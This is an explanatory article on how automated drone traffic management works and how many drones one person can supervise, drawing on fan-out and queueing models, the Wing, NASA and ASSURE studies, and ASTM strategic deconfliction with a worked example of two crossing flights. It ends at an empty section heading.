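# Overseeing automated drone traffic management when humans cannot follow in real time

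## How drone traffic is managed, and where people fit in

Unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM) is the set of services, rules and data exchanges that keeps drones apart at low altitude without human air traffic controllers directing each flight. Europe's version is called U-space. Both are mainly for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the person responsible for a drone cannot see it and so cannot steer it around other aircraft by eye. Parcel delivery and the inspection of long stretches of infrastructure depend on these flights.

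NASA conceived a framework for drone traffic management in 2013 and presented it to industry a year later. It first pictured private managers, each running a delegated piece of airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, instead wanted to keep authority over the airspace and have private companies supply services to the operators flying in it. The FAA's *UTM ConOps v2* (2022), which describes how the system should work, follows that division of labour throughout. NASA and the FAA formed a joint research team in 2016, and the FAA ran flight trials with industry, the UTM Pilot Program, in 2019 and 2020.

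### Why controllers cannot take drones on

Aviation today has two ways of keeping aircraft apart in flight, and both depend on people. Under visual rules, pilots look out of the window and steer clear of what they see. Under instrument rules, a controller follows every aircraft in a sector, authorizes its movements and talks to its pilot. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), written for NASA, describes the limits of each. Visual rules require someone on board to look out, while control from the ground requires surveillance coverage, room on the radio frequency and a controller with attention to spare. Ground control also requires a pilot who can answer, and a pilot may not be able to in an m:N operation, where m people jointly supervise a larger number N of aircraft.

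The number of drones expected makes this worse. The FAA cited a forecast of two to three million US drones by 2023 and thought daily flights could eventually reach the millions. Registrations were still well below that level in August 2022, at about 900,000, though they do not capture every aircraft. But even a modest share of the forecast traffic would overwhelm a system in which one person handles one sector by voice. Much of this traffic would also fly where controllers do not work. Near the ground, most airspace away from airports is uncontrolled and generally lacks the surveillance and radio coverage a controller would need. Even inside controlled airspace, controllers provide no separation service to drones below 400 feet, the ceiling of the UTM concept.

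UTM therefore replaces the controller's instructions with shared information. Each operator declares where its drone will be and when, and software compares the declarations. Messages travel over a data network instead of a voice channel. The FAA publishes the rules and closed areas and can look up active flights through its own data gateway, but it does not direct them. The operator is responsible for staying clear of other aircraft.

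The FAA's concept for drone traffic has no equivalent of the air traffic controller, who is accountable for every instrument flight in a sector and has a picture of all of them. This matters a good deal for oversight, because several companies may serve the same airspace, each looking after its own customers, and the complete picture exists only in the data they exchange.

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Implementation Plan* (2023), a report to Congress, notes that European regulations differ greatly from American ones, though the same companies intend to operate under both and to build to the same industry standards. In both places, the aim is to spare air traffic controllers extra work. In *Managing risk in controlled airspace*, published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Andres Van Swalm argues that controllers should deal with drones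 only by exception, for instance when one endangers a crewed aircraft. Van Swalm has a commercial interest in the question as the head of Unifly, which sells UTM software, but the workload argument is sound because routine drone traffic would compete for the attention that airliners need.

### One delivery, from order to landing

The first human decision about a delivery flight comes long before anyone places an order. The operator (the company or person responsible for the flight) must satisfy the FAA that its aircraft, software, staff and procedures are good enough for the area where it wants to fly. The FAA currently grants permission largely through waivers and exemptions. Companies that supply traffic software need an FAA letter of acceptance tied to those specific permissions, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). Proposed US rules would replace the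 letters with certificates. The FAA sent the final version of the main rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026).

When a customer orders a parcel, the operator's software draws up an operational intent, a declared plan made of blocks of airspace with start and end times. A single large block covering the whole trip would be simpler than a chain of smaller ones, but it would waste more airspace by shutting other drones out of space that this one occupies for only a few seconds.

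The plan goes to a service supplier, a company whose software plans, shares and checks flights for operators. The proposed rules call it an automated data service provider, and a large operator may act as its own. The supplier consults the discovery and synchronization service (DSS), a shared index used to find which other plans may matter and to check that the supplier's information about them is current. It then compares the blocks, and if two plans overlap, one flight has to move or wait. Delivery companies sharing the sky around Dallas already rely on this process, called strategic deconfliction. The operator is responsible for the result but may learn little about how it was reached. The FAA found that suppliers in the Pilot Program told operators so little about each conflict that finding a clear route became harder and slower.

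If the route passes close to an airport, the flight also needs permission to enter controlled airspace. The FAA already automates this permission for ordinary commercial drones flown within sight. It divides the airspace around each airport into a grid, and people set an altitude ceiling for each cell in advance. Software then approves requests below the ceiling in near real time, without a controller having to read them.

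Once a drone takes off, one person at a time, the remote pilot in command, is responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. This person may not fly the drone at all. It follows its route while software performs conformance monitoring, an automatic check that the aircraft stays inside its operational intent. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* notes that the proposed US rules refer to operations supervisors and flight coordinators instead of a pilot at the controls. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), a coordinator may not be in charge of more aircraft than one person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. This requirement does not specify a maximum number of aircraft.

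If police close a block of air ahead of the drone, a supplier with government approval for the task publishes the closure, the network alerts every operator whose plan it affects, and the delivery needs a new plan in mid-flight. If a strong wind pushes the drone out of its blocks, the supplier's software raises an alert, and the operator is supposed to bring the aircraft back. If that fails, the operator must warn other airspace users and have the drone do something predictable. Air traffic controllers are notified only if the drone poses enough risk to crewed aircraft and they could still act in time. If a helicopter appears with no declared plan, the drone may have to fall back on detect and avoid, which means sensing the other aircraft and manoeuvring away from it.

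After the drone delivers its parcel and returns, the supplier keeps the records. FAA staff can retrieve them to audit compliance or investigate an accident.

### Three layers, from hours to seconds

The protections around that flight fit a scheme from crewed aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, divides conflict management into three layers in its operational concept for air traffic.

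Strategic conflict management comes first. It arranges traffic so that fewer conflicts arise in the air, and for drones it consists mainly of strategic deconfliction. SkyGrid's *AAM Deconfliction*, which describes the company's traffic software, gives the lead time for this planning as minutes to hours. Most of it happens before departure, but ICAO uses "strategic" to mean only "in advance of tactical", so a change of plan halfway through a long flight can also count.

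Separation provision takes over in flight, keeping each aircraft at least a set minimum distance from hazards such as other traffic, terrain and bad weather. ICAO describes it as a repeating process of detecting a conflict from current positions and predicted paths, choosing a solution, communicating it and checking that it works. The time available is much shorter. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (2025) gives a typical figure of two to three minutes for methods that forecast paths and compute avoiding manoeuvres. Small drones in dense traffic may have less time, since they fly close together and a delayed landing or a gust can disrupt several plans at once.

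Collision avoidance is the last layer and acts once separation has broken down, when only seconds remain. ICAO does not let designers count it when they calculate whether separation is safe enough, because it would no longer be a backup if normal separation depended on it. *Conflict Management* (2003), from the international air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, explains that avoidance deals only with the imminent threat, while separation must also account for whether a manoeuvre would put an aircraft in another's path.

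For drones, the weak layer is the middle one, between advance planning and close-range collision avoidance. Wing and colleagues point out that UTM mostly covers planning, while current detect-and-avoid systems work at close range and have no information about what the other aircraft intends to do. Human controllers do most of their work in this middle layer today, separating airliners on instrument rules, but drones have no controller there and no settled automatic substitute. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (Sabet, 2026) describes the same gap and proposes that drones radio their next moves directly to each other and agree who gives way. In tests that combined real flights with simulation, this worked at low to moderate traffic densities. As traffic grew denser and radio conditions worsened, the drones had to fall back on more cautious behaviour.

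### Three roles for a person

People can oversee a system like this in three ways. They can approve each action before it happens, as a controller does when issuing clearances. They can let the system act by itself and step in when something looks wrong, which is roughly what a remote pilot does when a drone flies its own route. Or they can set the rules beforehand and review the results afterwards, as FAA staff do when they set altitude ceilings around an airport or go through a supplier's records.

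These roles need very different amounts of time. Approval takes a little human attention for every action, so the total attention needed rises with traffic. Watching may take less, but it works only if the person notices the problem, understands it and acts before the outcome is fixed. Rule-setting and review can take weeks, and they cannot rescue a flight that is already going wrong.

There is already some evidence that human monitoring is under strain. In the Pilot Program, some operators took up to two minutes to correct a drone's path after a conformance alert, although most of the software suppliers had expected this to take 30 seconds. The FAA does not report how many operators were that slow or why, so we can learn little from this about the limits of human reaction.

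The software can also use up the time a person would need. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated a drone that had strayed from its plan and had 60 seconds to get a new one accepted before declaring an emergency procedure. When 40 other flights submitted new plans within the same 30 seconds, checking a plan for conflicts took close to half a minute. That left about half a minute to work out a route, get the operator's agreement and send the change to the aircraft. This was one scenario with a deliberately simple checking method, and better software might be faster. Even so, human approval is hard to fit into that time, particularly if the same person is looking after other drones.

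The traditional approach is to let the automation run and have a human take over when it fails. Controllers have long warned against relying on this. IFATCA observed that if aircraft have been keeping themselves closer together than a controller's screen can resolve, the controller may be unable to tell where they are relative to each other, let alone give useful instructions. Wing and colleagues want operators to be able to use automatic separation without a pilot or controller in reserve, because a human backup would limit traffic to what humans can handle. They acknowledge that US regulations do not yet provide a basis for approving this. In its concept, the FAA still expects the remote pilot to be aware of a failing aircraft and intervene, although its later plan describes the pilot's "decreasingly active role". Those two expectations will be hard to reconcile as traffic grows.

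Some interventions are easier for a person to make. In Van Swalm's example, a U-space function lets a controller close a block of airspace with a single action, after which every drone inside it lands or leaves. The controller needs to know only that the airspace must be empty, not what each drone was doing. Harmless flights have to go as well, and the closure depends on the drones receiving the order and carrying it out.

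Anyone supervising large groups of AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions with tools or other software to pursue a task) faces the same choice of roles, a problem researchers study as scalable oversight. In both cases, the question is which of these roles people can still perform when coordination happens too fast for them to follow.

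## How many aircraft one person can supervise

Current US rules for small drones allow a person to be remote pilot in command of only one aircraft at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and flight operations. By November 2024, however, five US operators held certificates for package delivery in which a team shares responsibility for a larger number of drones, according to Saephan and Sadler in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. The proposed US rules set no maximum, so the limit will depend on what operators can show to be safe. Existing research suggests limits ranging from about four aircraft to about a hundred.

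### The fan-out formula

The usual starting point comes from research on robots. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long it keeps performing acceptably while nobody attends to it. The other quantity needed is interaction time, which is how long a person takes to put the robot back on track. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, set out an equation for it a year later. Applied to aircraft, it reads:

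fan-out = (time an aircraft can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 300 seconds before it needs attention, and each intervention takes 20 seconds. While one drone flies unattended, the supervisor has time to help 15 others, so one person can supervise 16 drones in total.

Sixteen interventions of 20 seconds take 320 seconds, which is one drone's entire cycle of flying alone and getting help. The supervisor is therefore busy for the whole shift, and the formula works only if each drone needs help just as the previous one stops needing it. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which remote pilots performed worse when they were busy more than 70% or less than 40% of the time. In this example, a supervisor would stay between those limits with 7 to 11 drones.

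The 300 seconds can also vary for the same drone. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treated the time a person can spend elsewhere as dependent on both the robot's autonomy and the design of the interface. For a drone, that time presumably also shrinks in gusty weather or crowded airspace.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the original formula leaves out an important factor, the time aircraft spend waiting for a person. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, summarize three kinds of waiting. An aircraft waits while the supervisor works out its problem and carries out a solution. Before that, it may also wait because the supervisor is helping another aircraft,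 or because the supervisor has not yet realized that anything has changed.

The denominator should include the time a drone waits for the supervisor as well as the intervention time. If each drone in the example waits an average of 20 seconds, the calculation becomes 300 ÷ 40 + 1, or about eight drones instead of 16.

More automation does not remove this problem. Cummings and Mitchell also studied a highly automated system in which the person stepped in only for exceptions. Queues should have been short, but delays in noticing what was happening still reduced the number of vehicles a person could handle by 36%. Better alerts can shorten those delays, but the person still has to understand each alert.

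### When many aircraft need help together

Fan-out is calculated from averages, which rarely describe the dangerous moments in drone traffic. One person might be supervising 40 delivery drones when police close the airspace ahead of them. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention, the last one waits 13 minutes before the supervisor starts on it. In Jessen's simulation, a straying drone had 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted. At this rate, the supervisor would finish with three of the 40 drones in that time.

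Suppose this happens once in an eight-hour shift and nothing else goes wrong. The supervisor spends about 13 minutes intervening, less than 3% of the shift. Averaged over the shift, that workload would seem to leave room for many more drones.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, partly solves this problem. Saephan and Sadler applied its simplest standard model to a remote pilot who handles one task at a time. In that model, the average wait before the pilot starts a task equals the average service time multiplied by ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the pilot is busy. If tasks take 20 seconds on average, the average wait is about 47 seconds when the pilot is busy 70% of the time, three minutes at 90%, and more than six minutes at 95%. Waits therefore become serious well before the pilot is busy 100% of the time.

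The model assumes that tasks arrive independently. Saephan and Sadler defend this for air taxis at different stages of flight making routine radio calls. The assumption fails during a storm or an airspace closure, which creates tasks for every aircraft in the area at once. To find its safe limit, an operator has to simulate those events separately.

A NASA team tested a similar situation in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022), in which sudden airspace closures forced pilots to reroute several delivery drones at once. The researchers varied how many drones each closure affected and how much the software helped. With more automated support, pilots responded faster, found more efficient routes and reported a much lower workload. Nearly all of them kept their drones out of the closed areas in every condition,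 even when they had to plan the routes manually. A burst of exceptions therefore need not overwhelm a person if it is small enough and the task is well defined. Because of the pandemic, the pilots took part remotely and gave spoken instructions to a researcher who operated the controls, so their response times are hard to apply to real operations.

### Wing's pilots and their 96 drones

Evidence that one person can supervise many aircraft comes from Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), Adams, Sanchez and colleagues at Oregon State University had Wing pilots supervise simulated deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas–Fort Worth. They analysed data from six pilots, excluding a seventh because of a mistake in the simulator settings.

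Each pilot completed two one-hour trials. In the first, about 30 drones were in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 bases. In the second, all the pilots had 24 bases and an average of 76 drones, with a peak of 96. The trials alternated quiet periods with three kinds of event: a crewed aircraft passing nearby, two crewed aircraft appearing in succession, and a change to bad weather. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity, on a 100-point scale where 60 or more meant overload.

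Average workload was about the same in the second trial (29.2), which had more than twice as many drones, as in the two versions of the first (28.5 and 29.4). Some events raised workload slightly, but none brought the pilots' average close to overload. The pilots' own ratings of their workload were lowest with the most drones, although every pilot did that trial second, when the job was more familiar.

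Wing's software assigned the orders and flew the drones. These pilots could pause the system so that no more drones took off, or order drones to land. Landing orders are so rare that the experiment left them out. The pilots therefore had one decision to make, whether to pause, and it took the same effort with 30 drones as with 96. They mostly watched for crewed aircraft. In the busiest trial, 54% of their glances went to the display of crewed traffic and 19% to the display of Wing's own drones.

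Researchers commonly divide situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, into noticing what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. *FleetScape* (2026) evaluated a mixed-reality display with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, and its researchers froze the simulation to ask pilots about all three. Adams and colleagues asked only about understanding and prediction, so their pilots' scores of between 93% and 96% correct are less reassuring than they first appear.

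However, most of those questions were easy. Each trial included 12 prediction questions about whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change, and the correct answer to ten of them was "no". The bad weather was a better test because it was the only event that required the pilot to pause deliveries. In the first trial, four of the six pilots had not paused them when asked roughly two minutes after the weather report changed, and three still had not when asked again three and a half minutes later. The pilots did better in the second trial, probably because they had learned to expect the change.

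These lapses show that a person can have plenty of spare capacity and still miss critical information. They are not evidence that 30 drones were too many, since the pilots did better with more drones. The test set-up may have contributed, because the pilots got the weather report as plain text on a slide instead of through the live tools they normally use.

Wing's role in the study also affects how far we can rely on its results. The pilots worked for Wing and used its simulator, its interface and an adapted version of its procedures at its own training facility. Wing staff triggered the encounters with crewed aircraft. Funding came through the Universities Space Research Association, and testing experienced staff on a real system has obvious benefits. But Wing would gain commercially from permission to assign more drones to each pilot, and the researchers hypothesized at the outset that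 the number of drones would make no difference. One of their stated aims was to inform regulators.

The study by Adams and colleagues suggests that adding drones creates little extra work in an ordinary hour if automation handles each flight and the person's main job is deciding when to pause the fleet. Adams and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones mean worse performance, because they tested only six pilots on one company's system, and those pilots never had to rescue an individual drone. The busiest trial was also flawed, because the average number of drones fell from 90 in the first week of testing to 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why.

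The same group tried to predict this result with a model, but its estimates were far too high. Their modelling tool, built for other purposes, adds the same workload for every extra drone. They replaced that rule with a logarithmic formula, w = a(1 + r ln n), where a is the workload of watching one drone, n is the number of drones and r, which they set at 0.5, controls how quickly workload grows. With this formula, going from 30 drones to 90 raises workload by about a fifth instead of tripling it. The model still predicted a workload of 78 for the trials with fewer drones and 92 for the busiest one, both deep in overload, while the pilots' measured workload was about 29.

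*Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025) followed up the experiment with a model of one pilot's workload while supervising a large fleet of delivery drones over a city. In the model, the number of drones had only a small effect, and the visual and mental demands of the task accounted for more of the changes in workload. This fits the experiment but is hardly independent confirmation, because it comes from the same research group and describes the same kind of job. If the model also keeps the logarithmic formula, the small effect of fleet size is partly a result of that formula.

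### Why other studies find much lower limits

Earlier NASA work was more pessimistic. Sadler and Brandt noted that performance had often worsened as people supervised more aircraft, though the number a person could manage depended heavily on the automation and the tasks involved.

The figure of four aircraft comes from NASA's Langley Research Center, as reported in Aerospace America, the magazine of a US aerospace engineering society. Langley researchers flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then ran simulations in which one person monitored several. Operators who saw static mock-ups of a screen with ten vehicles worried about the amount of information on it. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface.

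Virginia Stouffer, a consultant in the audience, told the magazine that the researchers had firmly called more than four aircraft "problematic". Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said more cautiously that the number depended on what the operator had to do. Four is therefore a reasonable warning about one interface, but it is based largely on what operators said about that interface, not on a measured point at which they began to fail.

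NASA's experiment with remotely piloted air taxis provides stronger evidence that the number of aircraft can matter. Twelve licensed pilots managed either four or twelve simulated aircraft between San Jose and San Francisco, and had to contact air traffic controllers at set points along the route. With twelve aircraft, they rated their workload near the top of the scale. They made mistakes such as using the wrong call sign with both four and twelve aircraft. A northbound flight needed seven calls, and with twelve aircraft each exchange took nearly 14 seconds on average. Twelve such flights would therefore require about 19 minutes of talking, however skilled the pilot was at watching a screen.

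The same pattern appears in wildfire work by the laboratory that ran the Wing study. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes a simulation in which certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant on a fire. The pilots had to take spoken orders from the person coordinating the aircraft, repeat them back, issue commands and keep clear of other traffic. They coped with four aircraft but performed worse when they had to avoid intruders, especially when two arrived at once from distant locations. Wing's pilots had far less trouble when two crewed aircraft appeared together, even with many more drones in the air.

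Julie Adams, who led both studies, told a NASA-backed working group in July 2025 that communication requirements affected workload more than the number of aircraft did, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). The air taxi results fit this explanation well.

OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, is at the other extreme. In its final field exercise, one commander used a swarm of 100 robots of different types to carry out missions at an army urban training site. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, found that the commander completed the missions, often in difficult conditions, but frequently crossed the overload threshold. A civil aviation regulator would also want to know what the commander missed while overloaded, because a drone flying over a city can hurt people who never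 agreed to take part.

The FAA also paid for research on this question through ASSURE, its university alliance for drone research. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), the final report of project A26, modelled two different jobs. One involved up to 100 identical delivery drones, each making a separate delivery. The other involved up to 11 aircraft of different types that had to coordinate while starting controlled fires along a ridge. The researchers chose these figures as scenarios for their models, not as safe limits. They had planned a simulation with human participants but dropped it in 2021 to expand the modelling.

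Much remains uncertain because of the limits of earlier studies, about 100 of which ASSURE reviewed. The studies involved between 2 and 20 vehicles, and none was a field test of the kind of mission operators want to fly. Most participants had no drone certificate or piloting experience. Researchers usually asked participants how hard they were working, and very few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft.

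These results conflict much less if each job is split into two parts. Some work, such as checking the weather and watching for helicopters, stays the same however many aircraft are flying. The rest, such as making radio calls or planning detours, increases with each additional aircraft. Wing's automation had reduced the second part to almost nothing, so adding drones changed little. Each air taxi required its own conversations, so going from four to twelve nearly overwhelmed the pilots. A limit taken from one job can be badly wrong for another, and the same is true of supervising AI agents.

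Samantha Emerson, who leads Aptima's work for the NASA-backed group, said in Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* that the density of nearby air traffic and the size of the monitored area also matter. A company could therefore make its supervisors' jobs harder by expanding into a busier part of the city, even if it kept the same number of drones per person.

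Adams was also first author on the ASSURE report. Much of what we know about very large fleets comes from one laboratory and its partners. That group has sometimes reported overload and sometimes not, so there is no sign that it favours one answer, but replication elsewhere would be valuable.

### Sharing aircraft across a team

In an m:N operation, a team can move work between people. Politowicz told the working group that the approach at Langley is to hand an "unhealthy" aircraft to another operator who can concentrate on it, while the first operator keeps the healthy ones.

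This is sensible for an isolated problem but helps less when many aircraft are in trouble, because everyone on the team may already be busy. If five people divide the 40 rerouted drones from the earlier example equally, the last drone in each queue waits 140 seconds instead of 13 minutes, which is still too long for a drone with a minute to spare. Handovers also take time, since the new operator has to find out where the aircraft is and what has already been tried. The team also needs a way to make sure that exactly one person is in charge of the aircraft throughout.

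The ratio of people to aircraft is by itself a poor guide to how well an operation can handle problems. Ten people supervising 100 drones as a team may cope well when one drone's motor fails, while ten people who each supervise ten drones separately may not, even though the ratio is the same.

### Too little to do

Performance can suffer when people have too little to do, even though low workload is usually a good result in these studies. Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand* quotes Hobbs, a human factors specialist, who warns that people are poor at monitoring automation when little is happening. A sudden emergency can then startle them.

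DroneLife, a trade publication, describes a related effect called vigilance decrement, in which attention to a repetitive monitoring task fades over time. It reports substantial fatigue even in relatively short shifts. The Wing experiment may show something similar. Estimated workload fell from one quiet period to the next in all three conditions, and the event that pilots most often missed came at the end of the hour. The researchers attribute the high initial workload to pilots not knowing what to expect, so the later decline may only reflect pilots settling in. An hour is also too short to show how someone performs near the end of a normal shift.

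Giving a bored supervisor more drones keeps them busier in quiet periods, but it also lengthens the queue of drones needing attention when a storm affects the whole fleet. There may be no number of drones that keeps a person alert on an ordinary afternoon and still leaves them enough capacity for a rare emergency.

Loss of skill is harder to study, and none of these experiments measured it. It is a concern because Wing's pilots almost never order a drone to land immediately, so they get almost no practice at deciding when to do it. As the automation improves, the remaining cases will be rarer and probably stranger. Regular simulator training could help if it includes events the pilots do not expect. Experiments would need to include the rare command to show whether people would still use it well.

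### Managing airspace instead of single drones

One way around the limits of one person's attention is to have the supervisor control units larger than a single aircraft. In a Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Janisch (2026) tested this with air traffic controllers. In simulations, the controllers had to keep airliners and other crewed aircraft moving safely near an airport while UTM software managed the drones in the same control zone. Janisch ran three experiments, improving the display after each one.

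In the first, controllers could draw geofences, boundaries that drones must stay outside. The display also showed the drones' planned actions and what limited their room to manoeuvre. Geofences kept drones out of closed areas but gave controllers little control over where the software sent them next, so a drone leaving one closed area could enter another area the controller wanted clear.

Janisch therefore added direct commands for the second experiment, so that controllers could tell a single drone to reroute, circle or land. Most controllers used an active strategy, steering individual drones around crewed aircraft much as they would steer an airliner. Others used a passive strategy, closing larger blocks of airspace without working through each possible conflict. The passive strategy was less efficient for the drones, but controllers preferred it when they were busy.

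The third experiment made the passive strategy easier by letting controllers close several areas at once. A new tool also highlighted where drones and crewed aircraft would conflict. Controllers could now see the conflicts but could not always resolve them, and aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed several times. Controllers who steered individual drones struggled most.

Across the three experiments, the passive strategy appeared to be the safest overall, while commands to single drones worked best as a last resort. Controllers tended to choose their own strategy, however, and the better ones may have chosen differently, so the results may partly reflect the controllers' skill. Still, the passive strategy's advantage makes sense in terms of fan-out. One closure can deal with 40 drones, so the controller's work depends much more on the number of areas to manage than on the number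 of drones inside them.

A controller who closes airspace to drones has to trust the software to clear it in time and to send the drones somewhere harmless. Janisch found that controllers could not predict the software's decisions well enough, and that closing airspace was a poor way to resolve a conflict that was already close. The dissertation recommends permanently separating drones from the standard routes of crewed aircraft and giving drones clearer rules for avoiding other crewed traffic. It also suggests assigning airspace closures to a second person, so that the tower controller does not have to manage drones and crewed aircraft at once.

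## Agreeing on conflict-free flight plans before take-off

One person can look after dozens of drones partly because strategic deconfliction has already separated most of their routes before take-off. Companies around Dallas do this using the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21), published in 2021 by ASTM, an international standards organization. ASTM's standards apply only where a regulator requires them or operators agree to follow them.

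### From a route to an accepted plan

To draw up an operational intent, the supplier's software first encloses the planned route in a chain of blocks of airspace, with neighbouring blocks touching or overlapping. Each block's start time is the earliest the drone might enter it, and its end time is the latest the drone might leave.

The supplier then sends the area and time of the flight to the DSS to find out who else plans to fly nearby. The DSS stores only a short reference to each plan, with a rough location and contact details for the supplier responsible, and it returns the references for plans that might overlap with the flight. Because it uses a coarse map of the airspace, it sometimes returns a nearby plan that doesn't overlap, but it is designed never to miss a real overlap.

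Next, the supplier fetches the exact blocks directly from the other suppliers. Each plan comes with a version number, which changes whenever the plan does.

The software can now compare the plans. Two plans conflict if a block from one and a block from the other share at least one point in space and their time windows overlap. The plan for a lower-priority flight has to avoid the plan for a higher-priority one. If the flights have equal priority, the later plan has to avoid the earlier one, unless the regulator allows them to overlap. ASTM deliberately lets each supplier decide how to find a new route or time.

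Once the supplier has a plan without forbidden conflicts, it submits the plan to the DSS together with the version numbers of all the nearby plans. If a number is missing or out of date, perhaps because someone changed a plan a moment earlier, the supplier has not seen every current plan, so the DSS refuses the submission. The supplier then has to fetch the missing plans and try again, which can happen repeatedly when suppliers replan many flights at once. InterUSS, an open-source project that develops software for the standard, has an automated test that submits an overlapping plan with a missing version number and checks that the DSS refuses it and lists the conflicting plans.

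If the version numbers are right, the plan becomes "accepted" and other suppliers can find it. Shortly before the flight, the operator or its software asks to activate the plan. The supplier must check again that its information is current and that no forbidden conflict has appeared.

The version check shows that the supplier had the latest plans, but the DSS does not hold the exact blocks, so it cannot check whether the supplier compared them correctly. A supplier with a bug in its overlap test could submit all the right version numbers with a plan that overlaps another supplier's. The other supplier might notice when it receives the new plan, but by then the DSS has already accepted it.

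### Two flights that cross

Suppose two delivery drones use different suppliers. We give their positions in metres east and north of a fixed point in the town. Flight A leaves (0, 1500) at 10:00:00 and flies due east to (3000, 1500). Flight B leaves (1500, 0) at 10:00:30 and flies due north to (1500, 3000). Both fly at 15 metres per second at a height of 70 metres. We ignore the climb and descent to keep the arithmetic simple.

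Each supplier cuts its route into five blocks 600 metres long and adds margins of 50 metres on either side, 10 metres above and below, and 10 seconds before and after. The routes cross at (1500, 1500), so only the middle blocks can conflict. Drone A enters its middle block after 80 seconds and leaves it after 120, so its window, including the time margins, is from 10:01:10 to 10:02:10.

| Middle block | Metres east | Metres north | Height in metres | Time window |
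|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 1200–1800 | 1450–1550 | 60–80 | 10:01:10–10:02:10 |
| Flight B, first attempt | 1450–1550 | 1200–1800 | 60–80 | 10:01:40–10:02:40 |
| Flight B, delayed by 35 seconds | 1450–1550 | 1200–1800 | 60–80 | 10:02:15–10:03:15 |
| Flight B, raised by 30 metres | 1450–1550 | 1200–1800 | 90–110 | 10:01:40–10:02:40 |

Flight B's supplier compares its plan with flight A's and finds that both include the same 100-metre square around the crossing, at the same height, between 10:01:40 and 10:02:10. Flight A's supplier submitted its plan first, so flight B's plan has to change.

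One solution is to delay flight B. A 30-second delay would open its window just as flight A's closed, so the supplier chooses 35 seconds and the drone leaves at 10:01:05. The other solution is to fly flight B higher. This leaves 10 metres between the two blocks, and the drone can leave on time while staying below the 400-foot ceiling (about 122 metres).

If both drones had flown their original plans on schedule, drone A would have passed the crossing 30 seconds before drone B, and they would never have come closer than about 320 metres. In this system, a conflict is an overlap between two reservations, which is much more common than a close encounter between two aircraft.

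### How large the blocks should be

Large blocks waste airspace. If both flights in the example had reserved their whole routes as single blocks, flight B would have waited more than three minutes instead of 35 seconds. But with small blocks, a gust or a navigation error can more easily push a drone outside its plan, where nobody has checked for conflicts.

ASTM requires drones to stay inside their blocks 95% of the time, which allows them to spend up to three minutes of every flight hour outside their plans. NASA's *Foundational Simulation Modules for Future CMSA Safety Benefit Assessments* describes a way to turn flight data into blocks that meet this requirement.

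Egorov, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of UTM Strategic Deconfliction Through End-to-End Simulation*, calculated how wide the blocks need to be. They simulated nine drones at a time in a square three kilometres across, with varying errors in speed and heading. With the largest errors, a drone needed a margin of 92 metres on each side of its route to stay inside its block 90% of the time, 146 metres for 95% and 274 metres for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore nearly doubled the width of the block.

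Egorov and colleagues also measured how often drones came too close to each other. With a margin of 50 metres and no extra time, this risk was 3.4% of what it would have been without deconfliction. With 600 metres and 15 seconds, it was about 0.005%. However, a 600-metre margin makes blocks 1.2 kilometres wide, which would waste too much airspace over a busy suburb. The conformance rate is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself, because two operators can both achieve 95% with blocks of very different sizes and very different levels of risk.

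Wind complicates this further. In *Simulation Studies of 4D Volume-based Pre-departure Strategic Deconfliction under Wind Uncertainty*, Pradeep, Lee and colleagues (2025) planned 1,000 simulated deliveries from two depots in the San Francisco area as if the air were still, then added wind. When the drones kept a constant airspeed, longer blocks did not always reduce near misses, but they did reduce the number of flights that could depart, particularly where many routes crossed.

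A delay caused by wind grows throughout the flight. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second into a headwind of 2 metres per second will be almost a minute late after 10 kilometres. When drones in simulations by Pradeep and colleagues kept their speed over the ground within 5% of the plan, there were no near misses. The simulations ran each combination of settings only once and switched off all separation in flight, so the figures are rough. Even so, better speed control looks more promising than continuing to enlarge the blocks.

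### What happened in NASA's field tests

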